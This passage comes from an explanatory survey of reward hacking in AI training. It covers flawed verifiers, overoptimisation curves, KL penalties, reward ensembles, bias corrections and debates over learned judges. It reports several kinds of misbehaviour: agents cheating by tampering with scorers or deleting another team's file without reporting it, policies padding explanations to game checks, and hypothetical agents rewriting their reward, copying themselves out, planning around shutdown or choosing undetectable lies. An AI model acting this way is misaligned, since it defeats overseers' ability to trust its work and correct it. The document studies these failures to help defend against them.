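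The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to try them all. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to a minimal set, and recall is the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites. The true reward combines them as 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

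Suppose three features determine a decision, and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Recall is 1 and precision is 3/8, so the true reward is 0.55. A verifier that only checks whether the cited features are sufficient gives this explanation the maximum score.

That sufficiency check is one of seven kinds of flawed verifier in the study. Before training, the researchers tested each verifier on ready-made explanations whose true reward they knew. Some explanations were faithful, while others left out reasons, cited every feature or stated the wrong decision. Selection error is the share of pairs in which the verifier scores the worse explanation higher, with each tie counted as half an error.

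They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on each verifier for 150 steps, while the exact program scored every attempt in the background. The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on 96 test cases. Where the table gives two results, they come from two training runs. The selection errors for the outdated rules and the language-model judge come from a second audit, on the rules used in training.

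| Verifier | How it differs from the exact check | Selection error | True reward after training | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | No difference | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | A model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |
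| 5% noise | Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| 15% noise | Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| 30% noise | Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |

The outcome-only check has a selection error of 0.504, so it is no better than chance at telling good reasons from bad ones. In training, nearly every attempt stated the right decision and scored 1. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the attempts in the group got the same score, so the model learned nothing.

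The sufficiency check did more damage because it kept giving a signal. In the first run, the model's score from the check reached 0.940 on the test cases while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features: the average rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got slightly shorter, so a check on length would have missed the extra features. The recall-only check has the same flaw and led to the same behaviour.

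Some verifiers gave badly wrong scores without harming training. At the end of training, the verifier with outdated rules gave rewards of 0.619 and 0.458, though the true rewards were well above 0.8. But it ranked explanations correctly most of the time, and group comparisons depend mostly on the ranking. The language-model judge scored the starting model at 0.884 instead of 0.731, which made the researchers expect reward hacking. But its selection error was low, and training on it worked about as well as training on the exact reward. This was one judge in one run, so it isn't evidence that such judges are generally safe.

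### What the audit could predict, and what did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the loss of true reward, compared with training on the exact check, in a formula:

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal

They estimated β as 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score the test explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which score them too low. In their explanation, an optimistic verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes the training signal. The formula fits the original runs well, but they worked it out after those runs had finished. For the outcome-only check, it predicts less than half of the actual loss.

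When the researchers repeated the work with different software, two language models and several training set-ups, they could not reproduce the size of the damage. The sufficiency check had originally reduced performance by 0.218 on average. In ten new runs, it reduced performance by between 0.017 and 0.096. The new estimates of β were also much smaller, at 0.57 and 0.18. The researchers tested several possible reasons for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none explained it.

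The direction of the effect replicated better. The sufficiency check reduced the true reward in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the number of cited features rose in all ten. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm for a given selection error, though the data are also compatible with almost no difference. A designer could therefore use the audit to choose between verifiers, but not to predict how much harm one will do.

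A poor result can also come from the training method. One run on the exact reward fell to 0.401 under an earlier training setup that used larger updates and didn't cap their size. Anyone comparing rewards needs to repeat the runs and, where possible, include a run with a reward known to be good.

Even an exactly computed reward may not be the right one. The researchers tested their trained models on real access rules from public software projects. The model that had learned to pad its explanations had the highest average score, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the untrained model. The difference could be due to chance, but the formula did not penalise padding enough to expose it. Separate precision and recall scores did expose the padding, because the padded explanations had a recall of 0.965 but a precision of 0.702.

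Designers without an exact program can still use this method by writing examples whose correct ranking is obvious. For the coding agent, they could take an honest report of a failed test, write one version that omits the failure and another that hides it among details, then count how often the judge scores an altered report above the original. This tests only the tricks the designers think of, and a policy may learn others during training. Arunkumar and colleagues also recommend a short trial run to see how often all the attempts in a group get the same score.

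### Training a fresh policy on the finished reward

When a reward model is trained alongside a policy, the policy may perform well even though the final reward model could not be used to train a new policy to do the same. The reward model may have rewarded the right first steps early in training, then lost that ability as newer data replaced the old. To check, researchers can freeze the reward model, train a new policy on it from scratch, and score that policy on the true objective.

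*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in place of people. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse.

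The likely reason is that the eight-million-step run gave the reward model few examples of how to get from random movement, where a new policy starts, to running. The original policy soon ran well, so most of the comparisons were between good attempts. With one million steps, the comparisons covered the whole range from bad to good.

A second experiment used a small world with two rooms, where the agent was supposed to stay in the inner room. The original policies usually stayed there, so the reward models had little data on the outer room, and some mistakenly gave parts of it very high scores. Some new policies went to those parts and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The researchers caution that both worlds are simple and that what helped here may not help at a larger scale.

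Language-model developers face a version of this problem when they reuse a reward model with a different policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on which language model they trained. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard accuracy test had the highest reward variance for every policy. The rewards it assigned rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them. A public ranking of reward models can therefore only narrow the choice, and McKinney and colleagues' test is worth repeating for each new policy.

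When a true reward is available, researchers can use measures such as EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) and STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) to find how far a candidate is from it without training a policy. Both remove differences that cannot change which policy is best, such as potential-based shaping and overall scale, and then measure what remains. In the corridor, adding the potential-based bonus would leave the reward at a distance of zero from the original, but adding the flat bonus would not. EPIC's result depends on which moves the researcher compares, so a set that leaves out the outer room would also miss the false peaks there.

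## Limiting the damage from an imperfect reward

A reward can pass an audit and still fail during training. Typically, the proxy reward and the true objective rise together at first, then the proxy keeps rising while the true objective levels off or falls. Designers can respond by limiting how far training moves the policy or by improving the reward.

### The overoptimisation curve

Tracking the true objective throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

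They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. The researchers chose the formulas because they fit the data, but the first also predicted new results. They settled on it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it held for n up to 60,000.

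For the reinforcement learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the slope α − β − β log d reaches zero when log d = 1.5, so the true reward peaks at d = 4.5. The gain falls back to zero when log d = 2.5, at d = 12.2.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
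| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping at any d between 3 and 6 gives at least 93% of the best possible gain. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so if the peak in this example came at step 1,000, further training would erase the whole gain by about step 2,700.

Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the proxy, which means that some responses are picked because their scores are high by chance. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, only half of the apparent gain would be real, but the true reward would still keep rising. They attribute the fall mainly to the second kind, which affects responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better within the range that people judged, the proxy learns to reward length,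 and the policy goes on to write answers far longer than anyone wants.

People sometimes prefer the worse response, a further source of error that the experiment leaves out because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments.

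### The same pattern with rubrics

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. A cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which makes it too expensive to use on every training attempt.

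The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the weaker judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but if it were always too harsh by the same amount, its whole curve would be lower. That could not make the curve turn down while the other kept rising. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors that changed along with the policy could. They also found that the model's late answers became repetitive and formulaic, which suggests that the decline was real.

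### When success and a specific failure rise together

A policy trained on a proxy can also learn something harmful while its true success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used rewards from Robometer and RoboReward, the two models that score robot videos, in separate runs. The table shows changes in percentage points from a starting policy that succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time.

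| Reward used in training | Right drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on edited video | +14.1 | +1.9 |

On a real robot arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

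Two common checks would have missed this. The success rate rose, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. The second figure was high because the robot achieved very little in most failures, which made them easy to recognise. Successes scored higher than wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

The explanation comes from the mathematics of the KL penalty. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to:

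(starting probability) × e^(score/λ)

Suppose 17% of the robot's attempts are initially successes that score 0.8, 14% are wrong-drawer failures that score 0.75, and 69% are other failures that score 0.2. With λ = 0.5, successes rise to 34% and wrong-drawer failures to 25%, because both score far above the failures they replace. If the wrong drawer scored only 0.2, successes would rise to 40% and wrong-drawer failures would fall to 10%. The reward must therefore rank successes first and also score each failure no higher than the other outcomes the policy could produce in its place.

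Designers can check this before training by scoring the starting policy's attempts and grouping them by outcome. Luo and colleagues used this method to predict which of three block arrangements would cause trouble in a stacking task. Training raised the share of wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had picked, but not in the other two. The check requires someone to name the failure and recognise it in the attempts.

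They fixed this by re-rendering each video with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, then scoring the new version. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, which led to the results in the last row of the table. The fix is convincing for simulated training, where a program can redraw the scene, but it would be harder to apply to real video or text.

### Why a completely safe proxy is rare

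*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. Equivalently, the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot cleans some of the rooms in a house, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. One proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because an extra clean kitchen can never outweigh a missed attic or bedroom. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen.

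Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans the attic half the time and cleans nothing else, while policy B cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. Policy A has the higher expected proxy reward (0.5 versus 0.4), but policy B has the higher expected true reward (1.4 versus 0.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot may choose among all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the two rewards' weights differ in a way that changes the ranking, the policy can do slightly more of what the proxy overvalues and slightly less of what it undervalues. The result is relevant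 to language models because they choose their tokens at random.

A useful unhackable proxy exists for nearly any finite set of policies, according to the corrected version of Skalse and colleagues' theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). However, a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't use the theorem to identify that proxy.

This definition is strict, because a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training never comes near them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour and counts reward hacking only when training on the proxy lowers the policy's true reward below its starting level. In the worked example, that happens only beyond a distance of 12.2. Between 4.5 and 12.2, the policy loses some of its gain but is still better than at the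 start. If the true reward were the drawer robot's success rate, its behaviour would not count as reward hacking under this definition.

### Penalising distance from the starting policy

Almost any proxy can go wrong somewhere, so a common defence is to keep the policy close to its starting point. The formula from the drawer example shows why this helps. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the starting policy, but the proxy scores one of them a point too high. The overrated response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with λ = 1, and 148 times as likely with λ = 0.2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the loss from using a proxy can grow exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/λ.

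Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL distance from the initial policy, training with a KL penalty gave no better true reward than training without one and stopping at the same distance. The penalty raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between proxy and true reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A KL limit also restricts harmless and harmful changes alike. The policies that learned to open the wrong drawer ended up about as far from their starting point as policies trained on rewards without this fault, so no limit on distance alone would have separated the two groups.

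A related problem is deciding how far to let the policy go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the limit to the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. If there are M comparisons and the KL budget is K, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

Raising K well above log M therefore adds risk without benefit. In this theory, the data can only help the policy pick the best of the responses that people compared, and the best of many random draws improves slowly with more draws. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would double log M, from 9.2 to 18.4, but increase the gain by only about 41%.

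The formula fit well in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The tests used best-of-n selection and a related method of reweighting responses. Reinforcement learning usually needs far more KL divergence than these methods for the same improvement, so the formula is better evidence of how slowly extra data helps than of an exact limit on a long training run.

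### Stopping on a separate measure

The most direct defence is to measure quality with a metric not used in training, and stop training when that metric peaks. In the medical experiment, stopping near step 240 would have kept a score of 31.2%, instead of an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. On science questions, stopping at the peak would have kept a score of 67.5% instead of 50.4%.

Frequent checks matter because a policy can collapse quickly. The small policy trained only on step scores learned in fewer than 100 steps to earn the maximum reward with an empty promise. Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the separate measure also mildly optimises against that measure, so its score is likely to be slightly too high. A final test on fresh prompts would correct for that.

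The measure must also be able to detect the failure. A designer who watched only the drawer robot's success rate would have had no reason to stop. Counting wrong drawers separately would have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to do so.

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and usually averages the scores. If five models make independent errors of about 1 point, the average is off by only about 0.45 points. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the models share, so if all five overrate confident answers by 1 point, the average will also be 1 point too high.

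Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on an ensemble of reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward as the ensemble grows, provided the models' errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists if the models share errors. Averaging helped in McKinney and colleagues' two-room world, probably because the models' predictions differed for places that were rare in their training data. Reward models for language often start from similar base models and are trained on the same human ratings, so they are likely to share more of their errors.

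### Collecting fresh labels

Judging the policy's current behaviour and retraining the reward model can prevent failures like the endless rallies in Pong. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add this much true reward:

β × d × log k

With the numbers from the worked example, four rounds at a total distance of 4.5 would add 2.5 to a gain of 1.8. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes that α and β are the same in every round, and it would imply unlimited gains from adding more rounds, which can't be right. The researchers say the formula must break down when each round covers too short a distance.

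New labels also repeat the judge's mistakes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

### Varying the rubric

Yang and colleagues tried to make the reward harder to exploit by changing it during training. A fixed rubric with an item such as "well organised" rewards the same trick on every prompt, for instance opening each answer with a bulleted summary. Their method, rubric dropout, ignores a random 30% or 50% of the items at each training step. Within a step, all the answers to a prompt are scored on the same items, so they can still be compared fairly. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

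| Items ignored | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout softened the decline in both subjects but did not prevent it. On science questions, the score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak. The ordinary run's best checkpoint scored higher than the late average of either dropout run. Dropout is therefore most useful when a designer can't check quality often enough to stop in time, and it adds almost no overhead because it needs no extra judging. It can't help with a quality that no item mentions, or with a mistake that the judge makes on every item.

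### Correcting known biases

Designers often find that a reward model favours one feature, such as length, and subtract a penalty for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can shift the problem to another feature. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a reward model and a length penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The answers became shorter but also overconfident, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

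The researchers attribute the change to length and confidence both being partial signs of quality, so when a policy can no longer gain from one, training pushes it more toward the other. Brevity may also explain some of the change, since a very short answer has little room for caveats. In either case, a designer who checked only the length would have concluded that the correction worked.

Designers usually test corrections for reward model bias on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the designer knows the true reward of every response in the set, because the trained policy may write responses unlike any of them. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported enough evidence to confirm success. The repaired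 reward models in *HARVE* also lack this evidence, because nobody trained a policy on them.

One recommendation is to train or select with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different policies, and then measure length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the results. These measurements would have revealed the overconfidence, but a bias could still move to a feature that nobody measures.

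*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for a more general guarantee. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for its repaired reward is no worse than a chosen reference policy. This guarantee rules out reward hacking in the looser sense, but an agent may still learn less from the repaired reward than it would from the true reward.

### How often trained agents cheat

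Developers already use several of these defences, yet their agents still cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for several of them:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
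|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The figures are imprecise (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

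Other tests give different rates because they use different tasks and definitions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Detection is also a source of error. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

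These tests measure behaviour but do not show which reward, if any, caused it, because the models also differ in their pretraining, demonstrations and safeguards. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between cheating and capability, and that its researchers suspect training methods, but this does not identify a particular reward. Showing that a reward caused the behaviour requires a comparison like the one with the drawer robot, where Luo and colleagues changed only the reward and kept the task, starting policy and training algorithm the same.

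An agent's surroundings also affect how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The agents were already trained, so the difference came from what they saw during the task.

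## Whether a learned model can judge what people cannot check

During training, a reward model also scores behaviour that people have not judged, either because they have not looked at anything like it or because they could not tell whether it was good. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on those scores.

### Dirt under the rug

Suppose a company is training a cleaning robot. The reward model receives pictures from a ceiling camera and a record of the robot's movements. People visit the room from time to time and label the floor clean (1) or dirty (0), but so far the robot has never swept anything under the rug. Two rules fit every label:

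| State of the room | "The floor is clean" | "The floor looks clean to the camera" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt in the bin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dirt on the open floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirt under the rug | 0 | 1 | None |

Both rules have zero training error, and they still would with a million more labels of the first two kinds. The reward model's design and earlier training determine which rule it ends up closer to. The camera rule may be easier to learn because it depends only on the latest picture, while the other rule requires tracking where the dirt went.

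Training the policy then makes the unlabelled case common. Suppose the bin is 20 steps away, the rug is 5 steps away, finishing gives a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.99. Under the camera rule, the discounted reward is 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 for using the bin and 0.99⁵ = 0.95 for using the rug. The best policy under that rule therefore always uses the rug and gets a true reward of 0.

A single label could decide between the two rules, but the result depends on what the person giving it can see. Someone who lifts the rug gives a 0, which rules out the camera rule, while someone who judges from the camera picture gives a 1, which rules out the correct rule instead. More labels therefore help only if the people giving them can see what the camera misses.

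### How much the labels leave open

Suppose an attempt has 100 steps, each with a reward from 0 to 1, and 5% of the steps fall in states unlike any that people have labelled. Two reward models that give the same rewards in every labelled state can still differ by up to 1 point on each of those five steps, so the labels leave up to 5 points per attempt unconstrained. If one policy earns 60 points entirely in labelled states, and another earns 58 in labelled states plus an unknown amount in five others, the second policy's total could be anything from 58 to 63, so people cannot tell from the labels which policy is better. If training raises the share of unlabelled steps to 40%, up to 40 points per attempt are unconstrained.

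This is a worst case. A model that has learned what dirt is might score the rug correctly without seeing a label for it, as most people would. The labels alone do not determine the rug's score, so the disagreement is about how the model generalises from them.

Even a reward model with low average error can lead to a bad policy. Suppose the model gives each cleaning attempt one score, and 1 in 1,000 attempts in its data ends with dirt hidden under the rug. The model scores those attempts 1 instead of 0 and scores all the others correctly, so its average error is 0.001. A policy that always hides dirt under the rug then gets a perfect score from the model but earns no true reward. Its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy, is 1 per attempt, the largest possible.

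A KL limit may not prevent this. If 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's attempts uses the rug, a policy that always uses it but is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence from the starting policy of only ln 1,000 = 6.9. In the worked example of overoptimisation, the best stopping point was at a KL divergence of 20, so a limit set there would allow this policy.

Average error limits the error on any one kind of case to the average divided by that case's share of the data. If the rug case makes up 1 in 1,000 examples, an average error of 0.0001 guarantees that its score is off by no more than 0.1. The guarantee weakens as the share shrinks, which is the same coverage problem that appears in Jia and colleagues' bound for learning from outcomes. For language models, almost any particular long response has such a tiny share of the data that the guarantee is useless, and the reward model's accuracy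 depends on how well it generalises.

### The case for a learned judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues that learning the reward could work for tasks well beyond those people can judge unaided. It assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, much as networks learned to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If both assumptions are true, people can train agents to do things that people could not do themselves.

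The second assumption has exceptions, because checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. Later results are mixed. People could compare clips of a simulated backflip in seconds, but experts needed days to grade two AI-written research papers. In PRIME's deliberately hard test, GPT-OSS-120B caught fewer than half of the flawed derivations that reached the correct answer.

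Leike and colleagues also give a simple proof that a suitable reward exists. They consider the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and reward the agent every few steps if its history so far is in that set. If at least one such history exists, the best policy under this reward behaves as intended. But the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn this reward from a reasonable number of labels, and Leike and colleagues don't claim that their approach is sure to succeed.

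"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes recursive reward modelling for work that people cannot judge alone. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task so they can train a second agent on it, and so on. For example, people training an agent to write a fantasy novel would judge its work with the help of assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel.

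An assistant that looks for counterexamples might extend the range of claims a person can check, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In computer science, for example, finding a route that visits every city once and returns to the start can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. Similarly, if a robot claims that the whole floor is clean, an assistant rewarded for finding dirt can point out dirt under the rug, and the person only has to lift one corner to check.

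The method can still fail if the assistants leave something out. If none of them checks whether the novel's plot is original, training may make the plot more or less original. Errors might also build up from one assistant to the next. In a chain of ten, if each assistant after the first were 95% as accurate as the one before, the last would be 63% as accurate as the first. Leike and colleagues call this an important open question and suggest that training assistants to look for each other's mistakes could make the process correct itself.

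### Why the judge might keep up with the agent

In an online discussion in 2022, an alignment researcher defended learned judges by asking why, if an agent that could plan only a day ahead became able to plan years ahead, the model that judges its plans would not improve in the same way. In the simplest design, one network both proposes plans and answers people's questions about what those plans would do. Both jobs use the same experience, so if the agent tries ten teaching methods and only the tenth works, the judge has that result too.

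The other participant worried that an agent that takes notes, uses tools and builds other systems may do more and more of its reasoning outside the network, where the judge can't follow it. The researcher replied that the agent would use a tool only if the judge approved of that step first, and that the judge would then see the result. But the researcher accepted that a network might use a fact when planning and leave it out when answering questions.

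Training can make a judge's answers differ from the information in its network. If people grade the judge's answers from the camera picture alone, they will mark "the floor is clean" as correct when the dirt is under the rug. A judge that predicts their grades then has a lower training loss than one that accurately reports the information in its network. Sharing a network with the agent therefore helps when labels are few but correct, but it can make the judge better at reproducing mistakes when labels are systematically wrong.

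### Rewards built from measurements

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who stated the reward hypothesis, propose a smaller role for the learned model. It would choose real-world measurements, such as costs, exam results and energy use, and combine them into a reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the combination, so a little human feedback could direct a great deal of training. Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes and criticises this proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

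This has advantages over scoring everything from human labels. Measurements are still available in situations that nobody has labelled, and they record what happened rather than someone's opinion of it. For example, a set of scales under the bin would show that the dirt never arrived.

Byrnes objects that an agent can raise each of these measurements in the wrong way. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every combination can be exploited. Silver says, in a podcast that Byrnes also quotes, that people's distress would show up in their feedback and the system would change course. He adds that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that the agent could then score well by controlling the feedback.

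The paint shaker example alone is a weak argument against the proposal, since a user would soon notice the missing step counter and complain. Forced feedback is a stronger argument because it prevents the user from correcting the agent, but it requires an agent far more capable and independent than a fitness app.

Another option is to reward only results that people have had time to check. One participant in an online discussion imagined giving an AI system $100,000 to invest and rewarding it only if it returned $1 billion and a year of checks found nothing wrong. This requires no learned judge, but the reward is extremely sparse. A critic objected that keeping people involved would remove most of the value of automation. The method also fails for work whose quality is still disputed after a year, as often happens in AI safety research.

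### Plans that go wrong before anyone can correct them

Byrnes is mainly concerned with future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement learning and choose between plans with a learned value function. That function learns from the rewards of past plans, so it is least reliable for new kinds of plan, which a creative agent will often produce. The reward normally corrects the estimate after the agent acts, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself onto outside computers or rewritten its own reward.

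Human behaviour shows that value and reward can differ. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they expect it to harm them, although taking it would feel good. Some people with an alcohol addiction take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their own reward. Byrnes points out that this is sensible for the person, but that an agent that changed its own reward would worry its designer.

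Designers usually deal with such failures by watching the agent, switching it off and fixing the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working until agents can plan around being switched off. In a 2025 reply to a comment on the essay, Byrnes predicted that the large companies would soon correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model in the usual way. Gray Swan's cheating rates from December 2026 support that prediction for some models but not others.

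Some behaviour cannot be tested until the agent has an opportunity to engage in it. A designer can plant a fake chance to escape, just like a fake password, but an agent that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes adds that a reward based only on visible behaviour can't distinguish between punishing a lie and punishing being caught. The earlier calculation of the penalty for false reports assumed a fixed chance of detection, but an agent that chooses its lies can look for those least likely to be caught. If the chance is 1 in 100, the penalty has to exceed 99 times the reward for a successful lie, and no penalty is large enough for a lie that nobody can detect.

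Byrnes uses fear of spiders as an analogy. If the brain gave a negative reward only when a spider was visible, a person could end the punishment by closing their eyes. People stay afraid with their eyes closed because their reward also responds to what they believe. Byrnes therefore suggests looking for rewards that depend on an agent's internal representations as well as its actions, but does not yet have a design that would work.

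Defenders of learned judges reply that learned classifiers already do well against adversaries, as when spam filters stop most spam. But a company can repair a spam filter after it fails, so this success is no evidence about failures that prevent repair. A judge as capable as the agent might foresee such a failure. Critics say that this judge would need goals and plans of its own, and that someone would have to make sure those were safe. These arguments concern agents that nobody has built. Byrnes thinks that friendly behaviour from today's language models is some real evidence of good tendencies, because they learned mostly from human text.

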